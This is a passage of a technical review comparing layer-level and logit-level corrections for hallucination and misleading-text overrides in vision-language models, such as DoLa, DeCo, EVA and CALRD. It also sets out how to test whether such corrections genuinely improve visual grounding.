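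A stable score also doesn't rule out a late-layer override. A late MLP that turns "blue" into "red" works on the vector at the last position, so it could make that change with or without access to the image. Removing visual tokens late can make a model faster, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a language prior.

### Corrections that leave the late layers alone

Some methods change the earlier layers and let the late ones run normally. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents D-LEAF, which finds layers whose attention is spread too widely over the image. In each of these layers, it takes the few heads that attend least to the image and replaces most of their attention pattern with that of the head that attends to it most.

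The researchers recommend correcting layers 0 to 25 of 32, because the logits of the leading tokens level off at around layer 26. They take this as a sign that the model has finished processing the image by then. They compared several ranges of layers by the share of captions that mention an absent object, and by an F1 score that also falls when captions leave out objects that are present:

| Layers corrected | LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions with an absent object | LLaVA-1.5-7B, F1 | Shikra, captions with an absent object | Shikra, F1 |
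|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 24.0% | 75.1 | 47.2% | 70.3 |
| 5–25 | 37.0% | 77.7 | 53.2% | 74.8 |
| 0–25 | 20.6% | 75.3 | 25.2% | 62.5 |
| 26–31 | 37.0% | 74.7 | 58.0% | 73.4 |
| 0–31 | 22.2% | 72.5 | 28.2% | 64.1 |

Without any correction, LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 47.1% of captions and had an F1 score of 77.2. Correcting layers 0 to 25 cut that percentage by more than half but lowered F1 by about 2 points. Correcting the late layers as well lowered F1 further in LLaVA but raised it slightly in Shikra, so leaving them uncorrected doesn't always preserve more of the correct content.

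The figures fit the visual-processing explanation poorly. In LLaVA, most of the improvement disappears when the correction starts at layer 5 instead of layer 0. Yet Fan and colleagues found that where the same model attends in the image barely matters in its early layers. When they forced all the visual attention in the first seven layers onto a single visual token, accuracy on GQA fell only from 61.95% to 61.51%. A correction in the first five layers is therefore unlikely to work by finding better visual evidence. It may partly work by shortening captions, which Yang and colleagues suggest is why the F1 score is lower.

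### Giving the late layers more language ability

PlaM starts from the opposite diagnosis to most work on language priors. Wang and colleagues argue that training on images damages the model's language ability, and that a model that reasons worse about the question also directs its attention to the wrong parts of the image. Their remedy is to mix the weights of the original text-only model back into the vision-language model:

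$$W^{(l)}_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W^{(l)}_{\text{text-only}} + \lambda_2 W^{(l)}_{\text{vision-language}}$$

PlaM merges language-model weights into only the matrices that control attention and leaves the MLPs unchanged. The merge starts between layers 16 and 29, depending on the model and benchmark, and always continues to the last layer. It therefore includes the layers that other researchers blame for bias towards language.

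Scores rose on every benchmark for all five models, usually by a small amount. The gains were 0.2 to 1.0 points on POPE and 0.6 to 1.8 on MMStar, whose questions require the image. Merging the weights in all layers was worse and lowered LLaVA's English MMBench score from 64.0 to 56.1.

The researchers tuned the starting layer and both weights separately for each model and benchmark, then reported the best result, so part of the gains is probably due to chance. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.0 unmodified and 53.1 with PlaM. Hiding the image from layer 30 onwards, with no other change, raised the score to 52.0, while hiding it from layer 28 onwards lowered it to 50.6.

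Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to language ability. For LLaVA on POPE, the best weights were $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.3$. If the two models' matrices are similar, the merged ones are about 1.4 times as large as the originals. This nearly doubles the scores that determine where each head attends, which sharpens its attention, and nearly doubles what the head adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the original matrices by 1.4, without the text-only model, would show whether the added language weights matter.

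The researchers cite the merged models' increased attention to the image as evidence of better grounding. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of attention from the question's words to the image rose from about 0.1 to 0.3. But this model gained only 0.14 points on GQA, the benchmark where its performance depends most on access to the image in those layers. So the extra attention is probably not the main reason for the higher scores.

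None of the nine benchmarks uses counterfactual images, so it remains unknown whether PlaM makes a model more likely to call a blue strawberry red. But PlaM made the late layers more like a language model without lowering scores on ordinary visual questions, which would be unexpected if those layers harmed visual answers mainly by being too much like a language model.

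## Correcting the final answer with earlier layers

Some methods run every layer as usual and change only the final logits, which is gentler than weakening an MLP inside the network, as *FADE* does. They read an earlier layer with the logit lens and combine its logits with the final ones. The main methods of this kind are DoLa, DeCo, EVA and CALRD. DoLa subtracts the earlier layer's logits and the other three add them, so they can change the same answer's score in opposite directions.

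Below, $E$ is the earlier layer, $L$ is the last layer, and $m^{(l)} = z^{(l)}_{\text{red}} - z^{(l)}_{\text{blue}}$ is the lead of "red" over "blue" at layer $l$.

### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, wanted text-only models to state fewer falsehoods. In their illustration, which involves the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability in the higher ones. They infer that late layers add factual knowledge, and they amplify what those layers add:

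$$s(w) = \log p^{(L)}(w) - \log p^{(E)}(w) \quad \text{if } p^{(L)}(w) \ge 0.1 \max_v p^{(L)}(v)$$

DoLa rules out every word below the cut-off. Without the cut-off, a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a very high score.

For two words that pass the cut-off, the lead under DoLa is $m^{(L)} - m^{(E)}$. This is what the layers after $E$ added to the lead, so DoLa discards any lead that existed at $E$.

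For $E$, DoLa chooses the candidate layer whose word probabilities have the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last layer's. The candidates come from one part of the network, such as the first or second half of a 32-layer model, and the researchers choose that part using validation data. The second half worked best for short factual answers and the first half for reasoning. Choosing the layer at random gave worse results than no correction.

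On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model to a gain of 2.8 in the largest. These tests suit the method because the correct answer has to come from the model's memory. If a photograph shows a blue strawberry, the late layers may add "red" from the same memory, and DoLa would then amplify the mistake.

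### Adding an earlier layer

DeCo makes the opposite bet. Wang and colleagues had found that correct object words often lose probability in LLaVA's last layers, so they add some of the earlier logits back. DeCo first lists the final layer's most likely words, which together hold about 90% of the probability. It then searches layers 20 to 28 of 32 for the layer where any of these words reaches its highest probability, and uses that layer as $E$:

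$$z' = z^{(L)} + \alpha\, p_{\max}\, z^{(E)}, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_w p^{(E)}(w)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying by $p_{\max}$ makes the correction weaker when the earlier layer has no clear favourite.

This rule does not check whether the late layers changed the answer. That matters less with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the top word. If both layers rank the same word first, their weighted sum does too, so DeCo can change a greedy answer only when the layers rank different words first.

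With greedy decoding, DeCo reduced the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image in all four models tested. The share fell from 45.0% to 37.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.8% to 41.2% in InstructBLIP. DoLa lowered this share in InstructBLIP but slightly raised it in the other three models. On POPE, DeCo increased LLaVA-1.5's F1 score from 82.2 to 86.7.

The choice of layer matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. When Wang and colleagues shifted the chosen layer at random by up to five layers, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 38.8% to 42.2% on 200 images. Using layers 1 to 16 had almost no effect, and layers 29 to 32 had little. Adding layers 29 to 32 would change little in any case, because their logits are the most similar to the final ones, and adding layer 32 to itself can't change a greedy answer at all. Wang and colleagues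 nonetheless take the weak result for these layers as support for their view that the last layers suppress the correct words.

Larger weights reduced hallucinations further but led to repeated words. Even a moderate correction can affect how a caption ends, because intermediate layers were not specifically trained to predict when it should stop. *RSHallu* (2026) makes this point about a similar correction for satellite and aerial images.

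### Comparing the earlier layer with and without the image

A high probability at layer 24 may itself come from a language prior. EVA, a method by Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations*, tries to separate the two by running the model a second time without the image. It compares the two runs at each of layers 20 to 28 and picks the layer where their word probabilities differ most. With $\tilde z^{(E)}$ for that layer's logits in the run without the image and $D$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the correction is

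$$z' = z^{(L)} + \alpha\, p_{\max} \Big[ z^{(E)} + D\,\big(z^{(E)} - \tilde z^{(E)}\big) \Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the part that depends on the image. However, EVA also adds all of $z^{(E)}$, including whatever the language prior contributed to it. Since $D$ can't exceed 1, the image-dependent part is often only a small adjustment to a DeCo-style correction. *NoLan* (2026) instead uses the difference between the final logits with and without the image.

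The results suggest that most of EVA's benefit comes from the part it shares with DeCo. With greedy decoding on POPE, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score was 82.2 without either method, 86.7 with DeCo and 87.1 with EVA. Removing the factor $D$ lowered MiniGPT-4's score only from 78.2 to 77.8 and Qwen-VL's from 86.3 to 86.1.

EVA's largest gain, 21.9 points for MiniGPT-4, came when the model sampled its words at random from the more likely ones. Adding similar logits together makes the top word more dominant, much like reducing the randomness of the sampling. EVA's weight goes up to 5, so this effect can be large. Switching the unmodified MiniGPT-4 from sampling to greedy decoding raises its score by 5.7 points, so part of EVA's gain probably doesn't come from visual evidence.

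EVA cut the share of Qwen-VL's captions that mention an object absent from the image from 46.0% to 6.8%. Zhou and colleagues warn that such low figures are explained by unusually short captions. On the full MME benchmark, EVA raised LLaVA-1.5's perception scores but lowered its recognition scores, possibly because subtracting the language prior also removes useful knowledge.

### Correcting only after a confident answer disappears

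CALRD, introduced in June 2026 by Li and colleagues, who also built Conflict-VQA, is meant to leave helpful late layers alone. For $E$ it uses the transition layer, the layer just before the largest change in word probabilities. It takes that layer's top word, $w^*$, and measures how confident the layer was in it and how much of that confidence survives to the end:

$$D_{\text{conf}} = p^{(E)}(w^*), \qquad \rho = \min\left(1, \frac{p^{(L)}(w^*)}{p^{(E)}(w^*)}\right)$$

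The blend weight is $\lambda = D_{\text{conf}}(1-\rho)$, and the corrected logits are

$$z' = (1-\lambda)\, z^{(L)} + \lambda\, z^{(E)}$$

Substituting the two definitions gives a simpler form:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; p^{(E)}(w^*) - p^{(L)}(w^*)\big)$$

The weight is therefore the drop in the word's probability. A word that falls from 90% to 10% gets a weight of 0.8, while one that falls from 2% to 0.2% gets 0.018, even though it lost a larger share of its probability. If the word's probability stays the same or rises, CALRD does nothing. CALRD repeats the calculation for every new token and needs no labels or training.

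### One example under three rules

Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a passage in the prompt says the car is blue. At the transition layer, "red" has a logit of 3.0 and "blue" has 1.0. At the last layer, "red" has 1.0 and "blue" has 2.0. For simplicity, assume these are the only two words and every method uses the same earlier layer.

The probability of "red" is 0.88 at the earlier layer and 0.27 at the last.

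**CALRD** uses a blend weight of $0.88 - 0.27 = 0.61$. The corrected logits are $0.39 \times 1.0 + 0.61 \times 3.0 = 2.22$ for "red" and $0.39 \times 2.0 + 0.61 \times 1.0 = 1.39$ for "blue". "Red" is now the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.70.

With $\alpha = 0.6$, DeCo gives the earlier logits a weight of $0.6 \times 0.88 = 0.53$. The totals are 2.59 for "red" and 2.53 for "blue", so "red" wins narrowly. If $\alpha$ were below about 0.57, "blue" would win.

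**DoLa.** Both words pass the cut-off. The lead of "red" becomes $-1 - 2 = -3$, so the probability of "blue" rises from 0.73 to 0.95.

| | Lead of "red" over "blue" | Probability of "red" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | +2.00 | 0.88 | red |
| Last layer, unmodified | −1.00 | 0.27 | blue |
| CALRD | +0.84 | 0.70 | red |
| DeCo, $\alpha = 0.6$ | +0.06 | 0.51 | red |
| DoLa | −3.00 | 0.05 | blue |

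DoLa might contrast the last layer with a different one. But because it selects the layer that differs most from the last, it is likely to select one that confidently favours another answer.

CALRD gives the earlier layer about 1.6 times as much weight as the final one here, compared with about 0.5 times for DeCo. Some of CALRD's advantage over DeCo could therefore come from a stronger correction rather than better timing.

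CALRD can miss an override because it detects one only when the visual answer loses probability. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, the visual answer can lose its lead even as its probability rises. This happens to "blue" between layers 24 and 32 in the invented strawberry readout in the section on the logit lens. If layer 24 is the transition layer, the blend weight is zero and CALRD leaves the wrong answer in place.

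### The same numbers when the late layers are right

Now suppose the photograph shows a blue strawberry. The earlier layer favours "red" because strawberries are usually red, and the late layers correct the answer to "blue". The logits are the same as before, so the calculations are too. CALRD changes the correct "blue" to "red", DeCo does the same by a small margin, and DoLa strengthens "blue".

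CALRD's two signals show that the late layers suppressed a confident answer, but not whether that answer was true. The method also looks for the point where the word probabilities change most, and a confident mistake followed by a repair produces a large change. A larger and more confident mistake therefore leads to a stronger correction in the wrong direction.

Comparing runs with and without the image should help in this case, but EVA's formula gives the comparison too little weight. Suppose that without the image the earlier layer gives "red" 4.0 and "blue" 0. The image then reduces the lead of "red" from 4 to 2, so the image-dependent part correctly favours "blue". But the divergence between the two runs is only 0.03, which reduces that part to almost nothing. With $\alpha = 0.6$, EVA ends with "red" ahead by 0.02, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the error worse. EVA might avoid the problem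 by choosing another layer where the image had a greater effect.

Li and colleagues didn't test CALRD on recoloured photographs, so we don't know how often it would undo a repair on them. The crossover results are somewhat encouraging. In all ten models, the image's colour took the lead on average before 75% of depth, where Conflict-VQA's median transition layer lies, so "blue" would usually be ahead by then. But CALRD begins its search much earlier, at 25 to 40% of depth, so it could also pick the layer just before the crossover.

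### Results on misleading passages

Li and colleagues compared the three methods on Conflict-VQA with greedy decoding. The table gives accuracy in percent. The truthful-passage column shows how well each unmodified model does when the passage agrees with the image:

| Model | Truthful passage, unmodified | False passage, unmodified | DoLa | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7 | 39.61 | 32.72 | 41.31 | 44.12 |
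| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7 | 36.20 | 40.10 | 38.03 | 41.90 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9 | 42.35 | 44.59 | 43.38 | 49.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2 | 65.61 | 66.22 | 63.79 | 70.15 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3 | 75.58 | 76.06 | 75.33 | 77.42 |

CALRD improved every model, by 7.2 points for LLaVA-1.6 and 1.8 for Qwen3-VL. DeCo lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.8 points, and DoLa lowered InstructBLIP's by 6.9.

More surprisingly, DoLa beat DeCo on the other four models. If these models fail because late layers override the answer the image supports, subtracting an earlier layer's predictions, as DoLa does, should make their answers worse. DoLa may have contrasted the last layer with one where the false answer already ranked first, or it may have helped on questions where the late layers shift towards the answer the image supports. Either way, a method's higher score on this test is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind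 the method is right.

LLaVA-1.5 also scores only 2.5 points lower with the false passage than with the truthful one, yet CALRD raises its score with the false passage by 5.7 points. That is higher than the unmodified model scores with the truthful passage, so part of the gain probably comes from something other than undoing the false passage's influence.

The false passage lowers Qwen3-VL's score by 15.7 points and LLaVA-1.6's by 12.5. CALRD recovers about an eighth of the loss for Qwen3-VL and more than half for LLaVA-1.6. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models gain less because their late layers already resolve more conflicts correctly, leaving fewer overrides to correct. But Qwen3-VL loses more points than LLaVA-1.6, so it still has many errors to correct. Most of its failures may therefore not involve a confident visual answer that disappears in the later layers.

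The gains on PhD-icc look larger. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 27.72% to 36.35% and InstructBLIP from 41.08% to 49.62%, and DeCo did better than DoLa on all five models. But these are yes/no questions, and a model that scores below 50% can improve by changing answers at random. If accuracy counts each question separately, reversing 19% of LLaVA-1.5's answers at random would produce the same gain:

$$0.277 + 0.19 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.277) \approx 0.36$$

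The gains for Qwen2.5-VL (51.30% to 56.20%) and Qwen3-VL (60.32% to 63.68%) are more convincing, because random changes wouldn't help a model already above 50%.

These figures are all net gains, so they don't show how many correct answers CALRD changed to wrong ones. Li and colleagues also don't report how CALRD performs when the passage is truthful, which is when it would be most likely to undo useful processing in the later layers.

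### Ordinary questions and captions

On POPE, where the prompt contains no misleading passage, CALRD raised the F1 score from 85.4 to 88.2 for LLaVA-1.6 and from 88.5 to 91.6 for Qwen3-VL. CALRD doesn't seem to introduce more errors than it corrects, at least on these simple questions.

CALRD's score there is higher than one published score for DeCo and lower than another. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, Li and colleagues report 84.5 for CALRD and 83.8 for DeCo, but Wang and colleagues report 86.7 for DeCo. Both papers report 82.2 for the unmodified model. The two DeCo scores differ by 2.9 points, which is more than CALRD's gain of 2.3.

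The two methods are also close on captions. With greedy decoding, 35.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an absent object under CALRD and 37.8% under DeCo. With beam search, which considers several candidate captions at once, DeCo did better, at 32.0% against CALRD's 34.7%.

### Which parts of CALRD matter, and what it costs

Li and colleagues removed parts of CALRD one at a time on LLaVA-1.6 with greedy decoding:

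| Version | Conflict-VQA accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.3 | 85.4 |
| Full CALRD | 49.5 | 88.2 |
| Without the confidence signal | 47.3 | 87.5 |
| Without the retention signal | 45.1 | 86.6 |
| Fixed layer at 75% of depth | 45.9 | 87.1 |

Without the retention signal, the blend weight depends only on the earlier layer's confidence, and CALRD loses more than half its gain on Conflict-VQA. This is the best evidence that the timing of the correction matters, not just its strength. Without the confidence signal, the weight is $1-\rho$, so a word whose probability falls from 2% to 0.2% gets a weight of 0.9 even though its probability was already low in the earlier layer. Removing this signal reduces the gain less, perhaps because one word is usually much more probable than the rest at the transition layer.

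Using layer 24 of 32 for every question keeps half of the gain on Conflict-VQA. The researchers chose this layer because it was the median transition layer, so it should be a fair choice. They conclude that the right layer varies too much between questions for any single layer to work as well. But they tested only one fixed layer, so another might have done better.

DoLa, DeCo and CALRD are fairly fast because they run the model only once for each token. On LLaVA-1.5, the time per token rose from 18.3 milliseconds to 19.8 with CALRD (8%) and 22.8 with DeCo (25%). CALRD was faster even though it reads every layer and DeCo reads only nine, probably because its code is more efficient. Chuang and colleagues measured an increase of 1 to 8% for DoLa on text-only models. EVA needs a second run without the image for each token, although that run is shorter because it has no visual tokens.

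### Combining several layers

Some methods use more than one earlier layer. For each token, Wu and colleagues' DAID adds the layer that attends most to the image and subtracts the earlier layer that attends least to it. With greedy decoding, this lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 49.6% to 35.9%.

In the ablation by Wu and colleagues, the share rises to 48.9% without the subtraction and only to 38.1% without the addition, which suggests that the subtraction matters much more. But the labels may be swapped. When Wu and colleagues set the subtraction's weight to zero in a separate test, both models got exactly the POPE scores that the ablation lists for removing the addition. If the labels are swapped, adding the middle layer matters much more than the subtraction.

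*MoLE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2025), a mixture of layer experts, adds logits from two other layers to the final logits and subtracts none. One is chosen from layers 29 to 31, and the other is the layer that attends most to the prompt, which includes the image. The prompt layer gets more weight as the caption gets longer, because attention to the prompt fades and hallucinations become more common. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image was 22.2% with neither layer added, 20.4% with the late layer, 18.0% with the prompt layer and 17.2% with both. With 500 captions, differences of a point or two could be chance, so it's unclear whether the late layer helps once the prompt layer is included.

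*Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tang, You et al., 2025) presents DCLA, a method that corrects the model's internal vectors instead of its logits. At each layer, DCLA compares the current vectors with a weighted average from all the earlier layers. If the cosine similarity between them falls below a threshold, it mixes in some of that average, and the following layers continue from the result. The layer just before supplies about 63% of the average, while a layer ten steps back supplies less than 0.01%. DCLA therefore mainly undoes part of the latest layer's update and can hardly restore an answer from much earlier layers.

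On Qwen3-VL-8B, DCLA raised the MME score from 2,414 to 2,429 and barely changed the POPE results, where F1 rose by 0.15 points and accuracy fell by 0.14. DCLA increased the time per question by 14% on this model but by 135% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In a preliminary experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Tang and colleagues applied the correction regardless of the threshold. Correcting layers 1 to 28 raised the MME perception score from 1,492 to 1,515, but also pulling the last four layers back towards their predecessors lowered it to 1,404. Most of that 111-point drop was in counting, position and reading text.

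## Testing whether a correction improves grounding

A correction can raise a benchmark score without making the model's answers depend more on the image. For example, it might shorten captions or make the model answer "no" more often. It might also worsen answers to questions outside the benchmark. Checking for these problems takes a test set built for the purpose and a few simple comparisons, most of which don't require access to the model's layers.

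### Four kinds of question

The test set needs at least four kinds of question:

| Kind | Image | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image agrees with the prior | Red strawberry | "What colour is this strawberry?" | Red |
| Image contradicts the prior | Blue strawberry | "What colour is this strawberry?" | Blue |
| Prompt contradicts the image | Red car | "The car is blue. What colour is the car?" | Red |
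| General knowledge beside an odd image | Blue strawberry | "What colour are most strawberries?" | Red |

A model that always answers from memory fails the second kind of question, and one that always reports the picture fails the fourth, as the open models that Lietzow and colleagues tested often did. The third kind uses a car because cars have no usual colour, so the model can't get "red" from a prior. Each of these questions also needs a version with a true statement, because a model that ignored all text would otherwise get full marks. Conflict-VQA supplies such pairs, and Visual-Counterfact supplies matched images for the first two kinds.

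For each kind, count the answers that the correction repaired (wrong before, right after) and those it broke (right before, wrong after). Here are invented results for 200 questions of each kind:

| Kind | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Right after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image agrees with the prior | 190 | 2 | 6 | 186 | −2 |
| Image contradicts the prior | 130 | 30 | 4 | 156 | +13 |
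| Prompt contradicts the image | 100 | 36 | 6 | 130 | +15 |
| General knowledge | 110 | 4 | 44 | 70 | −20 |
| All | 530 | 72 | 60 | 542 | +1.5 |

Testing only the second and third kinds would show a gain of 14 points. The overall gain is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. If a correction has no real effect, repairs and breaks are equally likely, and $r$ repairs and $b$ breaks typically differ by around $\sqrt{r+b}$. For the whole set, this typical difference is about 11 answers, close to the net gain of 12. For the general-knowledge questions, it is about 7, much smaller than the net loss of 40.

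The result also depends on what people will ask. Suppose 90% of real questions are of the first kind, 2% of the second, 3% of the third and 5% of the fourth. The expected change in accuracy is then

$$0.90(-2) + 0.02(13) + 0.03(15) + 0.05(-20) \approx -2.1 \text{ points}$$

Most of this loss comes from the first kind of question, where only eight answers changed, so a user with this mix of questions should test far more than 200 ordinary ones before deciding.

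### Choosing layers and weights on separate data

Most corrections require choosing a layer and a strength, and trying many combinations produces gains by chance. Suppose each of 20 settings changes 20 answers out of 500, and each change is equally likely to fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If the settings change different answers, the best setting will gain about 8 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points, even though none of the settings helps. Several published gains are smaller than this.

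Choosing the settings on one set of questions and running the final test once on another avoids tuning the settings to the test questions. All the questions about a given object, such as strawberries, should go into the same set, or the settings may still be tuned to the objects in the test.

*CAI* (2025) presents a method that adjusts selected attention heads. The researchers chose the heads and the size of the adjustment using LLaVA's pre-training data, which is separate from their test benchmarks. Wang and colleagues chose DeCo's layers after an experiment on 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and tested its captions on 500 photographs from the same collection. They advise choosing the layers again for other model families and sizes.

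### Fewer false objects, or fewer objects

A method can improve its CHAIR score simply by naming fewer objects. *FADE* compares several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and also gives recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mention:

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Recall | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.8% | 80.6% | 101.2 |
| FADE | 46.6% | 78.7% | 98.6 |
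| PAI (more attention to the image) | 35.6% | 74.8% | 107.6 |
| VISTA (adds a visual vector to the internal vectors) | 19.2% | 62.6% | 86.2 |

VISTA has by far the best CHAIR score, but its captions leave out more than a fifth of the real objects that the unmodified model covered. The share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image also fell, from 14.8% to 6.5%, so VISTA doesn't drop objects at random. PAI's captions are longer than the unmodified model's but cover fewer real objects, so checking length alone isn't enough.

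*Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) limits this trade-off by comparing only settings that keep at least 95% of the unmodified model's recall. Here the threshold would be 76.6%, so FADE would pass while PAI and VISTA would fail. The cut-off is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops researchers from giving up more recall to improve their main result.

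Caption length needs to be checked separately because false objects tend to appear late in a caption. In *ONLY* (2025), the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mention an object not in the image rises from 26.2% with a limit of 64 tokens to 55.0% with a limit of 128. The limit can also determine whether a correction appears to help, as with M3ID, one of the corrections tested there, which lowers the share to 21.4% at 64 tokens but raises it to 56.6% at 128.

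Giving both models the same token limit doesn't make their captions equally long. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) fine-tuned 32 attention heads and made object words less likely when those heads attended little to the image. In their main test, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 37% to 23%, but recall also fell from 0.78 to 0.70, and average caption length from 61.1 to 29.6 words. With a limit of 128 tokens, the share fell from 51.3% to 21.5%.

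The improvement is smaller when the captions compared are of roughly similar length. The corrected captions at the 128-token limit averaged 43.7 words, close to the 49.5 words of the unmodified captions at the 64-token limit. Those unmodified captions named an absent object 28% of the time, so the reduction at similar length is about 23%. Sandhu and colleagues note that a full comparison at equal length, with people judging the captions, is still missing.

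Training randomly chosen heads from the same layers in the same way left the share at 40% on a separate set of 200 images, compared with 10% for the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters, though the selected heads may still work partly by shortening captions.

### Simpler explanations for a better score

On yes/no questions, a correction can gain by shifting every answer in the same direction. If $m$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", adding a constant $c$ gives

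$$m' = m + c$$

The constant contains no information about the image, but it raises accuracy if the model was leaning too far towards "no".

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared such a constant with three methods that subtract the logits of a second run. Depending on the method, the second run uses a distorted image, misleading instructions or only the least informative visual tokens. On 9,000 POPE questions, the best constant raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three methods. They chose the constant on the same questions, but a single number can overfit only slightly. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had reported that methods of this type push answers towards "yes", so the methods' gains depend on whether the model previously said "no" too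 often.

For captions, part of the gain can come from making word choice less random. When LLaVA-1.5-7B sampled its words, 57.4% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The rate was 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a distorted image, and 50.0% with greedy decoding and no correction. Replacing VCD's adjustments with random noise of similar size lowered VCD's rate to 51.4%.

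These experiments didn't test DeCo or CALRD, and a switch to greedy decoding can't explain gains over a model that already used it. A constant shift could still explain part of the gains DeCo and CALRD show on POPE. A fair evaluation would therefore compare each correction with the best constant shift found on the tuning questions and with random changes of the same size.

Published baselines are no substitute for rerunning the unmodified model, because published scores for the same setup can differ. For example, DeCo has two published POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, 86.7 and 83.8. With beam search, the DeCo paper and the one by Li and colleagues both report 86.7, so the difference with greedy decoding isn't a general failure to reproduce DeCo.

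The scores of unmodified models vary just as much. The three greedy-decoding scores FADE reports for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO photographs average 85.9, higher than both the 82.2 in those two papers and CALRD's corrected score. For unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues report 80.8 and FADE reports 87.7, a gap several times larger than CALRD's gain on that model. Differences in prompts, image processing or software could explain these gaps. A gain is meaningful only when the original and corrected models answer the same questions under the same conditions.

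### Blurring the image and removing parts of it

If an answer depends on a visual detail, removing that detail should usually change it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses this idea to test three open models on twelve benchmarks. The researchers blurred each image at seven increasing strengths, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every strength.

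On average, 29% to 48% of answers never changed, depending on the model. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept answering that some cows were eating hay when the correct answer was grains, and its explanation shifted from describing the image to describing what cows usually eat.

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, about half of the answers never changed as the images were blurred. Under the strongest blur, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the benchmark gives credit for answers that don't change when visual detail is removed.

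A model can rely on the image and still give many of the same answers when the image is heavily blurred. Suppose a model says "no" whenever it can't see the object. Under heavy blur it says "no" to everything, so every answer that was originally "no" stays the same. On a balanced test, that is about half of the answers, and nearly all of them are right because the object is absent. Overall accuracy falls to about 50%. These results would be almost the same as those of the real models, even though this model needed visual evidence for every "yes". Reporting unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this explains the result.

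Removing visual tokens raises a similar problem. In *Seeing without Looking* (May 2026), Lan, Walter and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model. Accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

Random deletion rarely removes a whole object, though. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens, so an object that covers 5% of the image takes up about 29 of them. The chance of deleting all 29 is $0.75^{29}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The image encoder also mixes information between patches before the deletion, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, so the remaining tokens may describe deleted parts of the image.

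Their edits to the image itself are more informative. Blacking out 75% of the picture lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 94% to 76%, and removing the picture lowered it to 50%. They also replaced an object in the image, such as a baseball glove, with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was in the image. The correct answer was now "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, compared with 27% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 35% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

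A good way to test a correction is to replace an object in each image and ask whether the original object is there, because the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". Better grounding should lower the share of "yes" answers on the edited images and keep it high on the originals, whereas a general shift towards "no" would lower both. Someone should check the edited images by hand, since a second object of the same kind, such as another glove in the background, would make "yes" correct.

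### Closed models and larger models

Users of closed models usually receive only text, and sometimes output token probabilities, so they can't apply the logit lens, change a layer or tell whether a late layer caused an error. They can still use the four kinds of question, blurred images and swapped objects, because these tests need only the model's answers. They can also test remedies that need no internal access, such as asking about the image before supplying a passage that might mislead the model. They should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model.

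Results from open models can't replace these tests. Most of the evidence on late layers and how to correct them comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and photographs of everyday scenes. Even among these models, a method that helps one may not help another. On InternVL3-8B, none of the five corrections that FADE compares reduced the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image, compared with the unmodified model. A much larger model might have fewer overrides or make errors for other reasons.

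### Flagging an answer for review

When a middle layer and the last layer disagree, a system could ask a person to check the answer instead of changing it automatically. This would suit cases where either the text or the image might be wrong. If a clinician's note says the left lung is affected but the scan seems to show the right, a correction that always restores the middle layer's answer could overrule a correct note, so the system could ask a radiologist to check both.

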